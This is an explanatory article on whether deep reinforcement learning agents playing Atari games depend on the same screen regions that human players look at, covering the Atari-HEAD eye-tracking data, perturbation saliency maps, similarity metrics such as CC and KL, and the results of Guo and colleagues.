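# Do deep reinforcement learning agents attend to what human players attend to?

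## What "attention" means for a human player and for a trained network

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to act by trial and error. Atari 2600 games are among the most common tests of it, and since people can play the same games from the same screen, researchers can compare how a person and a network respond to the same image. An eye tracker records where the person looks. For the network, researchers work out which pixels its decisions depend on, then check whether those pixels are where people look.

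In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran and Short, 2020) shows one frame of the game beside two heat maps. One map comes from a gaze model, a network trained on eye-tracking records to predict where a person would look. The other marks the pixels that most change a trained agent's output when altered, and it covers more of the screen. This comparison leaves open whether the agent is attending to the wrong things or just to more of the right things, and whether matching maps would mean that the agent plays for the same reasons a person does.

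Both questions lean heavily on the word "attention", which means quite different things for an eye and for a network.

### How an agent learns to play from pixels

In this field, an agent is a neural network that takes in observations and chooses actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set a pattern that many later Atari agents followed. The game produces a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels, 60 times a second. Mnih and colleagues turned each picture grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked the latest four together, since a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image and outputs one number for each legal action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game). The network receives only the pixels, the list of possible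 actions, a signal when the game ends, and a reward equal to the change in the score, without being given the rules or the location of the ball.

The agent's policy is its mapping from what it observes to its choice of action. Training changes the network's weights so that the policy brings in more reward, with later reward counting for less than immediate reward. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. At time t, training tries to raise this sum, where r_t is the reward at step t:

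R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a common default, a point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of a point now, and with γ at 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003%. In Breakout, a player who misses the ball loses a life almost at once, but the number of lives left affects the outcome only near the end of the game. An agent trained with a low γ therefore gains very little from using the pixels of the lives counter.

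Two training algorithms come up repeatedly in this research. DQN (Deep Q-Network), developed by Mnih and colleagues, estimates the discounted reward each action would lead to and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), uses batches of the agent's own play to adjust the action probabilities directly, and removes the incentive to shift them very far in any one update.

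According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the same network design and training procedure worked across the Atari games, but a network trained on one game could not play another well. So "what the agent attends to" always refers to a network trained for one game. A human player, by contrast, uses a visual system developed over a lifetime of other activities.

### How people look at a screen

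Human vision is sharpest at the fovea, a small area in the middle of the retina, so people have to point it at whatever they want to see in detail. The eye does this in quick jumps called saccades, and between them it rests briefly on one spot, which is called a fixation. People move their eyes two to four times a second, according to *Visual search patterns during exploration of naturalistic scenes*, and see much less well during each movement. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Every saccade fits that definition because it selects where a person uses their sharpest vision.

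In a fast game, looking in the wrong place can go badly. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), the eye-tracking dataset behind much of this research, includes an example from Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The player was looking at a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink car hit the chicken. People take around 250 to 300 milliseconds to respond to what they see, so the player had no time to look at the pink car and react.

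Overt attention means looking at something, which shows in where the eyes point. Covert attention means attending to something without looking at it. Hermann von Helmholtz was probably the first to study covert attention systematically, according to *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*. In a darkened room, he kept his eyes fixed on a small pinhole and found that he could still attend to a region away from it. Lindsay describes the modern version of the experiment. A participant stares at a central point while a cue marks a spot off to the side, and then a striped pattern flashes up. People do worse at judging the pattern when it appears somewhere other than the cued spot, even though their eyes don't move in either case. So covert attention is also a limited resource, and an eye tracker cannot record it.

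People rely on memory for much of what they are not looking at. In *Predicting human visuomotor behaviour in a driving task*, Johnson, Sullivan and colleagues (2014) modelled people in a driving simulator who had to follow another car while holding a set speed. Their model updates its information about one task at a time. While the driver looks at the car ahead, their estimate of their own speed depends on working memory (the small store of things a person is keeping in mind) and becomes less reliable over time. Once the uncertainty is large enough, given how important the task is, the driver is likely to look at the speedometer. The model reproduced how long people looked at each thing fairly well, but did much worse when the researchers removed the uncertainty.

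Where people look depends partly on the picture itself. Edges, colour contrast, brightness and motion attract the gaze automatically, which vision scientists call bottom-up attention. Top-down attention comes from the task. *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations for gaze behavior characterization* describes a classic experiment in which people's eyes followed markedly different paths over the same painting when their instructions changed. According to *Adaptive Gaze Strategies to Reduce Environmental Uncertainty During a Sequential Visuomotor Behaviour*, someone making a sandwich looks at the knife, the jelly jar, the bread and the plate before handling each one.

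Johnson and colleagues also tried a standard bottom-up model on their drivers, and it predicted significantly fewer looks at the car ahead than people made. Someone playing Breakout also has a task, which should mostly determine where they look. But Lindsay mentions experiments in which people told to look at one target looked at a conspicuous distractor instead.

### What "attention" refers to in a network

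The agent's heat map in the Breakout example is a saliency map, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) developed the method that produced it, called perturbation saliency, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The method blurs a small patch of a frame, runs the trained network again, and measures how much the output changes, then repeats this for patches all over the screen. In Pong, for example, blurring a patch that contains the ball gives the policy less certain information about where the ball is. The method's big advantage is that it works on agents that were not designed with attention in mind.

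Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, the central study in this area, note that such a map often passes for the agent's "attention map". The name is a bit misleading. Nothing inside an ordinary agent has to pick out the bright patches and turn the others away. A researcher computes the map from outside, after training, and it measures how sensitive the output is to each patch. (Whether it measures even that faithfully is a dispute of its own.)

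Some networks have an attention layer, which computes explicit weights over regions of the input. The network uses these weights while it plays, so researchers can read them directly. Guo and colleagues point out that adding an attention layer requires changing the architecture and training the network again. Researchers therefore can't use these weights to explain an agent that was built without an attention layer.

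An agent comes closest to having a human gaze when it sees only part of the screen, has to choose which part, and misses what happens elsewhere. *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) builds such an agent by dividing the Atari screen into a grid of five by five positions. At every step, the agent makes a move in the game and chooses where to point its sensor next. It keeps the last four patches as a stand-in for working memory. Large sensor movements reduce its reward, because longer saccades take people more time.

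CR-Eyes has attention in something close to the human sense under Lindsay's definition, because it controls a limited resource. An attention layer fits the definition more loosely, since it controls what flows through the network, but usually only after the whole frame has come in. An ordinary agent's saliency map does not fit the definition at all, yet Guo and colleagues, and Saran and Short, compare such maps with human gaze.

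### Why the maps should differ even when nothing is wrong

A standard convolutional agent receives the whole frame at once, as a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels that is coarse by human standards but equally coarse everywhere. Its filters process the corners the same way as the middle, and using a pixel in the corner takes no more computation than using one next to the ball. An agent playing Freeway might well fail to make use of the pink car, but the car's pixels would still be in its input.

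Memory pushes in the same direction. A person can glance at the number of lives once and remember it. The DQN of Mnih and colleagues has no record of anything older than its four stacked frames, so if the number of lives affects its decision at all, the network has to read that number off the screen again at every step, and a good saliency map should mark it every time. Players hardly ever look there. (Some agents do carry a memory from frame to frame, including the ones that Greydanus and colleagues examined, so this applies to them with less force.)

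One would therefore expect an agent's map to spread wider than a gaze map, even if the agent and the player relied on the same information. Guo and colleagues did find that people typically attend to fewer regions than agents do. So a disagreement seems more worrying when the agent's output barely depends on something that players look at than when it depends on something that no player looks at, since the player may simply be remembering that thing or watching it without looking directly at it.

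Guo and colleagues, and Saran and Short, all take this view, and each group uses a similarity score that mainly penalizes the agent for neglecting places where people look. They argue that a human look is sufficient, but not necessary, to show that a feature matters. "Sufficient" seems a little too strong given what Lindsay reports about distractors, though a skilled player probably wastes few looks mid-game.

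### What the comparison is for

Despite this much mismatch, researchers compare saliency maps with human gaze, mostly because the maps have no correct answer to be checked against. Without one, somebody has to look at each map and decide whether it makes sense, which is slow and very easy to get wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this is why earlier work on Atari agents stayed qualitative. The gaze of skilled players gives researchers a reference from outside the network, so they can score each map and compare thousands of them.

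The comparison might also help to catch agents that score well for bad reasons. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and the brightness of those pixels indicated a strong expert agent's most likely move. They then trained networks to predict the expert's moves. Control networks got random values in the same pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. All the networks scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly, with the networks given real hints focused on the hint pixels.

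They also showed 31 students Breakout videos of one agent of each kind and asked which had the more robust strategy. After watching the plain videos, 15 students picked the agent that relied on the hints and 11 picked the control. After watching the same videos with saliency maps added, 8 picked the agent that relied on the hints and 18 picked the control.

The researchers in that experiment knew where to look because they had put the cue there themselves. A shortcut is a cue that predicts reward or the right action in training but is not what the task is about. One that arose by accident could be anywhere on the screen and might look like an ordinary part of the game. Human gaze could help researchers notice it. People playing Breakout watch the ball, so an agent whose map highlights something in the margin but not the ball would stand out even to a researcher who had no idea what the shortcut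 was. But a map that highlights the lives counter would look odd too, and there is nothing wrong with using the lives counter. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to intervene, for instance by removing the suspicious cue and seeing whether the agent can still play.

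## How gaze and saliency maps are recorded and scored against each other

To notice that an agent's map leaves out the ball, a researcher needs a person's map and the agent's map of the same frame, and a score for how well they match. Making and scoring the maps involves several choices, some of which change the score a lot.

### The Atari-HEAD recordings

Zhang and colleagues recorded the Atari-HEAD data at the University of Texas at Austin. Four people played 20 Atari games for 117 hours in total. They sat 78.7 cm from a screen 64.6 cm wide, while an EyeLink 1000 eye tracker recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. The researchers calibrated the tracker on 16 points before every trial and checked it on the same points afterwards. In those checks, the average error was 0.40 degrees of visual angle, or a little over half a centimetre on the screen. Many objects in these games are small,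 so a much less accurate tracker would often have put the gaze on the wrong one.

The dataset holds 328 million usable gaze samples, but these represent very roughly a million fixations, spread over 20 games. That estimate assumes two to four eye movements a second over 117 hours of play. A sample is a single reading from the tracker, and a fixation produces hundreds of them. The players took 7.9 million recorded actions, one per frame, so each frame has about 41 samples on average, most of them from the same fixation.

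Each trial started the game from the beginning and lasted 15 minutes, followed by at least 15 minutes of rest. For each game, one player also kept playing until the game ended or two hours had passed. The data therefore contain far fewer late-game frames than early ones.

### Playing at a third of the speed

In Atari-HEAD, the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held a key down, the game ran continuously at 20 frames a second instead of the usual 60, and most players reportedly find the slower speed comfortable. Zhang and colleagues call this semi-frame-by-frame play.

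They slowed the game partly because, at full speed, players usually respond to an earlier frame than the one on screen when they act. In their Breakout example, the player correctly moved left, but did so 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, late and missed the ball. A network trained on that recording would learn to pair "left" with the wrong frame. Slow play also gives people time to look at everything relevant to a hard decision. In Frostbite, a player needed one fixation and 217 milliseconds for a simple frame, but a sequence of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds for a complicated one. Players also get less tired and so blink less, which matters because the tracker can't record a closed eye. Guo and colleagues add that eye movements at the original speed were too rushed and inaccurate to serve as a reference.

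Slow play also puts the person in something like the agent's position, since the game waits for an agent to choose its action too.

People don't normally look at a game that is slowed down or stopped between frames. With a reaction time of 250 to 300 milliseconds, someone playing at 60 frames a second has to anticipate where the ball will be 15 to 18 frames from now. At 20 frames a second it's five or six frames, and on a stopped frame there is nothing to anticipate. Slow play probably involves less looking ahead and more direct looks at things that a hurried player would watch from the corner of the eye. This helps the comparison, because the eye tracker captures more of the player's attention, but the human maps then describe people who had more time to think than they would at normal speed.

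Lorenz and colleagues checked how long each frame stayed on the screen in Asterix, Seaquest and H.E.R.O. Most frames lasted 50 milliseconds, so most of the recordings show continuous play at 20 frames a second, a third of the usual speed. The pauses were mostly short, and players mainly used them in complex situations, so the least natural gaze comes from the hardest moments.

### Experts, amateurs or novices

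Papers that use Atari-HEAD don't agree on who these four people were. Guo and colleagues call them experts. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the recordings as amateur play. Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani (2020), in *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games*, call the players novices who were familiar with the game environment. (They also give 28 million actions for the dataset. At 20 frames a second, 117 hours holds only about 8.4 million frames, so the 7.9 million from Zhang and colleagues must be right.)

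The human players were amateurs. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the sessions, describe them as "amateur players who were familiar with the games".

The players' scores partly justify calling them "expert". In Breakout they averaged 440 points in 15 minutes, against 32 for the human players in a 2015 paper on DQN. In the longer session, one of them reached the game's maximum of 864. In eight of the 20 games, their best scores were comparable to or better than the world records that Zhang and colleagues list. The record holders played at normal speed, though, and Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should submit scores from their study for competition.

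The advantage also varies a lot by game. Guo and colleagues say the players performed about 35 times as well as humans in earlier research. In the six games they study, the 15-minute averages range from about 1.05 times the 2015 human scores in Freeway to about 14 times in Breakout, so the figure of 35 presumably depends on the two-hour sessions. In Enduro, which is not among the six, the players averaged 336 points, well below the 861 another group had reported for people.

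Amateurs with time to think are probably good enough for comparing people with agents. Their gaze only has to land on things that help a person play well, and they did play well. Their maps are not evidence of how top players look at a game at full speed.

### From gaze points to a map

The tracker produces points, but the agent's saliency map has a value for every pixel, so researchers usually turn the points into a map as well. They centre a small Gaussian (a bell-shaped blob) on each gaze point, add the blobs together, and scale the result so that all the values sum to one. The standard deviation of each blob is usually one degree of visual angle. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) explain in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that this width is roughly the area a person has in focus during a fixation, and that it also allows for error in the tracker.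 One degree is about a forty-fifth of the width of the Atari-HEAD screen.

In research on photographs, many people look at the same picture, and their combined blobs form a fairly smooth map. The benchmark used in the paper by Bylinskii and colleagues has 39 viewers per photograph. Each playthrough of an Atari game is different, so a given frame normally has one viewer, and its map has only one or two blobs.

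Some researchers reduce the gaze data further. Thammineni and colleagues keep only the last gaze point recorded on each frame. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* does the same and uses only every fourth frame. Keeping only the last point hardly matters on a frame that lasts 50 milliseconds, but on the complicated Frostbite frame it would discard everything except the end of the player's search. Zhang and colleagues let the game stop because of frames like that one.

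### Predicting gaze on frames that nobody looked at

Recorded gaze only covers frames that people saw. Agents make mistakes that people don't and often fail to get far into a game, so much of what they see isn't in the recordings. Guo and colleagues wanted to compare agents with people on the agents' own frames, including those just before an agent loses a life, so they trained gaze models to stand in for the missing data. Lorenz and colleagues had to do the same for CR-Eyes because its games never matched the recorded ones.

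A simple rule, such as "people look at the thing they control", would not work. According to Guo and colleagues, players rarely look at their own character. They often focus on a few of several identical-looking objects, and they divide their attention when more than one object matters.

The gaze model takes the same input as many Atari agents, four small grey frames. Three convolutional layers condense these into a stack of small feature maps, and three deconvolutional layers expand the result back to full size. A final step makes the values positive and scales them to sum to one, so the output estimates, for each pixel, the probability that a person would look there. Guo and colleagues train a separate model for each game on about 16 of its 20 trials and test it on the rest. They hold out whole trials because neighbouring frames are almost identical, and a model could otherwise do well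 on a test frame by having seen the one before it during training.

On the held-out trials, the models averaged 0.968 on AUC, 0.562 on CC and 1.411 on KL (all defined below) over the six games. Random predictions score 0.5, 0 and 6.1. CC ranged from 0.447 to 0.666 across games. Guo and colleagues list 0.666 for Ms. Pac-Man and 0.447 for Montezuma's Revenge, but the models that came with Atari-HEAD have nearly the same scores with the two games reversed, so the two columns were probably swapped.

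In *AGIL*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded three amateurs playing eight games and gave their gaze model two extra input channels, one for motion and one for image features such as contrast. The motion channel improved predictions slightly, mostly in Venture, where the speed of the monsters matters. The image features did not improve predictions overall. With the motion channel and data from only one 15-minute trial, the model reached an AUC above 0.94 in seven of the eight games.

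All of these tests use frames from people's own games. Researchers need the model most for frames that only agents reach, but nobody can check its predictions there because no human gaze was recorded. Many agent frames will look much like human ones, particularly early in a game, and on those the model should be about as accurate as it was in the tests. The reference is weakest for an agent's worst blunders, because if the agent reaches a hopeless position that no player ever got into, the "human map" for that frame is a guess based on better positions.

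### Mapping what the agent's output depends on

On the agent's side, Guo and colleagues use perturbation saliency, which Greydanus and colleagues define as follows. Call the current frame I. First make a blurred copy of the whole frame, A, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Then choose a point (i, j) and build a mask M, which is highest at that point and falls off around it as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame mixes the original and the blurred copy, pixel by pixel:

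Φ(I, i, j) = I · (1 − M) + A · M

The altered frame is nearly all blur close to the point and unchanged far from it. Earlier methods covered that area with a grey square instead, but the network might react to the square's own edges and colour.

Next, run the network on both versions. Just before it computes its action probabilities, the network produces one raw number for each action, called a logit. Write π_u(I) for the list of logits. The saliency of the point is half the squared distance between the two lists:

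S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

Suppose a Breakout agent has three actions, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 on the original frame. Blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 1. The differences are 1, 0 and −1, their squares add up to 2, and S is half of that, or 1. If blurring a brick only moves the middle logit from 1 to 0.8, S is 0.02. The ball changes two logits, each by five times as much as the brick changes one, but its score is 50 times as high. Affecting two logits doubles the score, and squaring turns the fivefold difference into a 25-fold one. Squaring therefore makes the brightest parts of a map stand out more than the underlying changes would.

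Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because they gave sharper maps. As a result, S would be above zero if blurring a patch raised every logit by the same amount, even though the action probabilities would be unchanged.

Doing this for every pixel of an 80 by 80 frame would mean running the network 6,400 times. Greydanus and colleagues compute S only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs, and then stretch the small map to full size. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) describes the stretching as bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with a blend of the neighbouring values.

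Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, so their map doesn't show what their agents remember from earlier frames. The same method works for other outputs, and they use it to make a second map for the network's estimate of future reward, which often highlights quite different places. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the blur method to an inner layer of the network.

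Guo and colleagues add one last step so that they can compare the map with human gaze. They divide every score by the sum of all the scores:

P(i, j) = S(i, j) / Σ S

The agent's map now sums to one, like the human map, and the ½ cancels out. The map shows only how the agent's sensitivity is distributed across the screen. Two agents could have the same map even if one reacts strongly to the ball and the other barely reacts to anything, as long as the proportions are the same. Guo and colleagues then averaged the maps of five agents trained the same way from different random starting points. The five maps agreed closely, with an average CC of 0.924 between pairs.

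### Four scores for a match

In the formulas below, P is the agent's map, Q is the human map, and i runs over the pixels.

Pearson's correlation coefficient (CC) measures how far the two maps rise and fall together:

CC(P, Q) = cov(P, Q) / (σ_P σ_Q)

Here cov is the covariance of the two maps, and σ_P and σ_Q are their standard deviations. CC is 1 if one map is a scaled copy of the other, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they are opposites. CC is symmetric in P and Q, so it doesn't distinguish between places that only the human attends to and places that only the agent attends to.

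Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) treats them differently:

KL(P, Q) = Σ Q_i ln( ε + Q_i / (ε + P_i) )

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, each pixel contributes the human share multiplied by the logarithm of the human share divided by the agent's share. A pixel contributes nothing if people never look there (Q_i = 0), regardless of the agent's share, and a lot if people look there often but the agent's share is close to zero. Identical maps score 0, and higher scores mean a worse match.

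The other two scores can use the gaze points without blurring them. For normalized scanpath saliency (NSS), the researcher rescales the agent's map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where the person looked. An NSS of 1 means that the map's values at those points average one standard deviation above its overall mean. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, NSS behaves much like CC. Researchers still regularly use NSS and KL outside games, for example in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026).

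AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a map has a higher value at a place where the person looked than at a place where they did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because only the order of the values matters, a map with faint values across the entire screen can still get an excellent AUC if the places people look at have the highest values. This is how the gaze models can have an AUC of 0.968 and a CC of only 0.562. People look at only a small part of an Atari frame at a time, and it is not very hard to rank the rest below the ball.

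### A worked example

Divide a frame of Breakout into just four regions, and suppose that a person's map and two agents' maps look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Map | Ball | Paddle | Bricks | Score | CC with human | KL from human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Agent B | 0.9997 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 1.34 |

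Agent A depends on everything the person looks at, in the same proportions, but half of the saliency in its map falls on the bricks and the score. Agent B depends on the ball and almost nothing else.

The CC calculation first subtracts each map's mean, which is 0.25 for all three. The human map becomes (0.55, −0.05, −0.25, −0.25) and agent A's becomes (0.15, −0.15, 0, 0). The products of the matching regions sum to 0.09. The squared values sum to 0.43 for the human map and 0.045 for agent A's, so CC = 0.09 / √(0.43 × 0.045), or about 0.65. The same steps give agent B about 0.97. Omitting the paddle lowers agent B's score very little, because the paddle's value in the human map is slightly below that map's average.

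For KL, the bricks and the score drop out, because the human map has zeros there:

Agent A: 0.80 ln(0.80/0.40) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Agent B: 0.80 ln(0.80/0.9997) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.0001) ≈ −0.18 + 1.52 = 1.34

Lower is better, so agent A has the better score this time. Nearly all of agent B's penalty comes from the paddle, where the human share is 2,000 times the agent's.

If four of the person's five looks went to the ball and one to the paddle, agent B would also score better on NSS (1.27 against 0.85) and AUC (0.9 against 0.8). Only KL does not favor agent B. Guo and colleagues report KL alongside CC because it penalizes an agent less for attending to places where the person did not look.

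They describe KL as a score that penalizes the agent only when it fails to attend to places where people look. That isn't quite true. Agent A neglects nothing and still gets 0.69 instead of 0. Its map has to sum to one, so every bit of attention to the bricks leaves less for the ball and the paddle. In general, if an agent keeps the human proportions but puts a share s of its map in places where people never look, then

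KL = −ln(1 − s)

KL is 0.11 when s is 0.1, 0.69 (agent A's score) when s is 0.5, and 2.30 when s is 0.9, which is well above agent B's score. The two agents would tie if about 74% of agent A's map lay outside the human regions. KL therefore penalizes moderate extra attention lightly and a map that spreads over the whole screen fairly heavily. A high KL could come from either cause, and someone has to look at the maps to find out which.

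The constant ε can also affect the KL score. If agent B's map had exact zeros in place of the 0.0001s, its KL would be about 6.7 with the ε that Guo and colleagues use (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) and about 4.1 with the one in Atari-HEAD (10⁻¹⁰), even though the agent and the person are the same. This makes it risky to compare KL values between papers whenever the maps contain zeros. Atari saliency maps probably contain many, because much of the screen is plain background, which blurring leaves unchanged. A player who looks at the empty spot where the ball is about to arrive could therefore add a large penalty to an agent's score.

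Bylinskii and colleagues measured how strong this effect is on real gaze maps. They started with a perfect prediction and set a random quarter of its salient pixels to zero. CC fell from 1 to 0.85, while KL rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform map.

The same kind of disagreement between metrics appears in Atari-HEAD. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict gaze in Breakout from motion alone and from image features alone. Motion did better on CC (0.206 against −0.005), NSS and AUC. On KL, where lower is better, motion scored 13.1, worse than both image features (4.4) and random predictions (6.1). Most of a Breakout screen doesn't move, so the motion map is zero nearly everywhere, and KL penalizes it heavily when people look at stationary objects.

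*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) addresses disagreements like these by treating a model's prediction as a probability distribution and deriving from it the best possible map for each score. Maps made for the same score from different models then looked more alike than maps made for different scores from the same model. An agent's saliency map doesn't come with a probability distribution of where a person would look, so this method does not carry over directly. The practical substitute is to report more than one score, as Guo and colleagues do.

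### What a score has to beat

A CC of 0.3 means little without knowing what a trivial map would get and what another person would get.

Of the trivial maps, a blob in the centre causes the most trouble. People tend to look at the centre of a picture whatever it shows, partly because photographers put the subject there. On the photographs that Bylinskii and colleagues used, the same central blob for every image scored a CC of 0.38 and an AUC of 0.78. One viewer's gaze, used to predict where the other viewers looked, scored 0.53 and 0.80, so on AUC it was hardly better than the blob. A variant called shuffled AUC deals with this by comparing the places people looked at in one image with places they looked at in other images. On this metric, the central blob scores 0.51, about chance.

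Games have biases of this kind too. Lorenz and colleagues found that human gaze over a whole episode of Seaquest was mostly at the centre of the screen. An agent whose map was bright in the middle for some unrelated reason would score higher because of this. The natural check would be to score a fixed map, such as the average gaze for that game, or a human map from a different frame. With photographs, a human map from a different picture gets a CC of 0.20.

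Guo and colleagues also use two other maps as controls. The first shows how far each part of the picture moved between two frames, and the second comes from the Itti-Koch model, a classic bottom-up model based on colour, brightness and orientation. These controls show whether an agent resembles a person more than it resembles a simple detector of moving or conspicuous things. Both predict human gaze poorly. Over the 20 games in Atari-HEAD, the CC with gaze is between −0.08 and 0.08 for the Itti-Koch map and between 0.07 and 0.21 for the motion map. An agent that reacted only to conspicuous pixels would therefore score close to zero against people, and one that reacted only to motion would score somewhat higher.

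The width of the blur also affects the scores, because the measuring method accounts for some of the extra spread in agents' maps. On an 84 by 84 frame, the human blobs have a spread of one degree of visual angle, or about two pixels across and three pixels down. The mask in perturbation saliency has a standard deviation of five pixels, and the saliency scores sit on a grid five pixels apart. If a person and an agent both relied only on the ball, the agent's spot would probably still be wider than the person's, and their CC would fall short of 1.

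A perfect score is also out of reach because people don't all look at the same places. Bylinskii and colleagues estimated the limit for photographs by checking how well one group of viewers predicts another, then extrapolating to infinitely large groups. They estimated a maximum AUC of 0.92. The Atari gaze models score higher. Zhang and colleagues argue that a demanding game with clear rewards draws people's gaze to the few things that matter, which makes it much easier to predict than the gaze of someone idly looking at a photograph.

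For Atari, *AGIL* comes closest to a human-to-human comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained a gaze model on one player and tested it on further play by the same person or by a different one. The average CC was 0.478 for the same player and 0.387 for a different one. The second figure isn't a strict ceiling for agents, because part of the shortfall from 1 is the model's own error, and because Guo and colleagues compare their agents with the smooth output of a gaze model, which is probably easier to match than one person's actual gaze. Still, the average CC of 0.320 that they report for trained agents is far below 1 but only 0.067 below the score for a different player.

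## Comparing ordinary agents with human gaze in six Atari games

The CC of 0.320 is one result from a larger set of comparisons that Guo and colleagues presented in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They wanted to know how similar an agent's map is to a person's, and whether that similarity is related to how well the agent plays. They varied the length of training, the discount factor and the situation on the screen. They did not alter individual objects in a game to see whether the agent would play differently, so their results mostly show associations, and the causes are open to argument.

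### The agents and the frames

The six games are Breakout, Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest (a submarine shoots at enemies and has to surface for oxygen), Frostbite (a small figure jumps between ice floes to build an igloo) and Montezuma's Revenge (an explorer looks for keys and treasure in underground rooms). All the agents in the main experiments use PPO with its default settings, except for the discount factor in experiments that study its effect.

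Guo and colleagues used five agents in each condition and averaged their maps, which matched closely. They report 540 agents in total, or 18 sets of five for each game. They tried only seven discount factors, so they presumably counted the same agent again at each stage of its training.

They had a trained agent play each game until it ended, then drew 100 frames from the recording. All the maps for a game come from those 100 frames, including the human maps, which the gaze model predicts, and the maps of untrained agents, which would never have got that far themselves. Because the frames stay the same, any change in similarity during training has to come from the agent's network. But each game's results come from a single playthrough, and 100 frames from one playthrough are much less varied than frames from 100 different playthroughs.

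An earlier version of the study, *Human versus Machine Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), covered seven games. The seventh was probably Space Invaders, which still appears in an appendix table in the final paper.

### What training adds

The agents' maps had an average CC of 0.170 with the human maps before training and 0.320 after. More than half of the final similarity was therefore present before the agents had learned anything.

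According to the 2020 version, an untrained convolutional network already responds to contrast in the image. Atari games mostly show small bright objects on a plain background, and blurring a plain background changes nothing, so even a network with random weights will have a map that highlights objects, which people also look at.

Training changes which objects the map highlights. In Breakout, the agents gradually came to depend on the ball and the paddle, as people do, and in Freeway on the chicken. The Seaquest agents were slower, and in one example frame they still had not settled on the right object after 5.12 million training steps.

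The similarity between the agents' maps and the human maps sometimes fell during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, it fell at first and rose only later. In Freeway, it dropped slightly at the end of training because the agents had also learned to use the chicken's starting point at the bottom of the screen. The Freeway agents ended up playing almost perfectly, so that drop was probably not a step backwards.

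### Does similarity track the score?

Guo and colleagues measured the similarity between the agents' maps and the human maps at ten stages of training, along with the agents' average score over 50 games at each stage. They calculated how strongly similarity correlated with score. As a control, they repeated the analysis with the motion map and the Itti-Koch map of conspicuous features in place of the human map.

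The table gives these correlations for each game. Guo and colleagues reverse the sign of KL, so a positive number always means similarity went up with the score.

| Game | Human (CC) | Human (KL) | Motion (CC) | Motion (KL) | Itti-Koch (CC) | Itti-Koch (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.664 | 0.622 | 0.641 | 0.550 | −0.661 | −0.215 |
| Freeway | 0.878 | 0.888 | 0.765 | 0.080 | −0.078 | −0.878 |
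| Frostbite | 0.791 | 0.620 | −0.087 | −0.443 | 0.688 | −0.900 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.819 | 0.809 | −0.586 | −0.806 |
| Seaquest | 0.824 | 0.930 | −0.116 | 0.419 | −0.653 | −0.641 |
| Average | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.404 | 0.283 | −0.258 | −0.688 |

The paper's main text reports averages of 0.813 and 0.790 for the human map and 0.404 and 0.251 for motion. The last figure doesn't quite match the appendix, where the five games average 0.283, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

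The averages cover five games because the Montezuma's Revenge agents never scored a point, and a constant score can't correlate with anything. The KL correlations for Breakout (p = 0.054) and Frostbite (p = 0.056) narrowly miss significance at the usual 0.05 level, although the main text describes the correlation as significant in every game. With ten data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.632 to be significant at that level.

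Missing the threshold by so little hardly matters in itself, but ten points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. For Breakout's 0.664, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.91. Breakout also has the smallest gap between the human map and the motion control, at 0.664 against 0.641. The two maps are difficult to tell apart there because people look at the ball and the paddle, which are also the things that move.

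### Ten checkpoints that all improve with time

The agents' scores generally went up during training, and so did the similarity between their attention and human gaze. Any two things that go up over the same period will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

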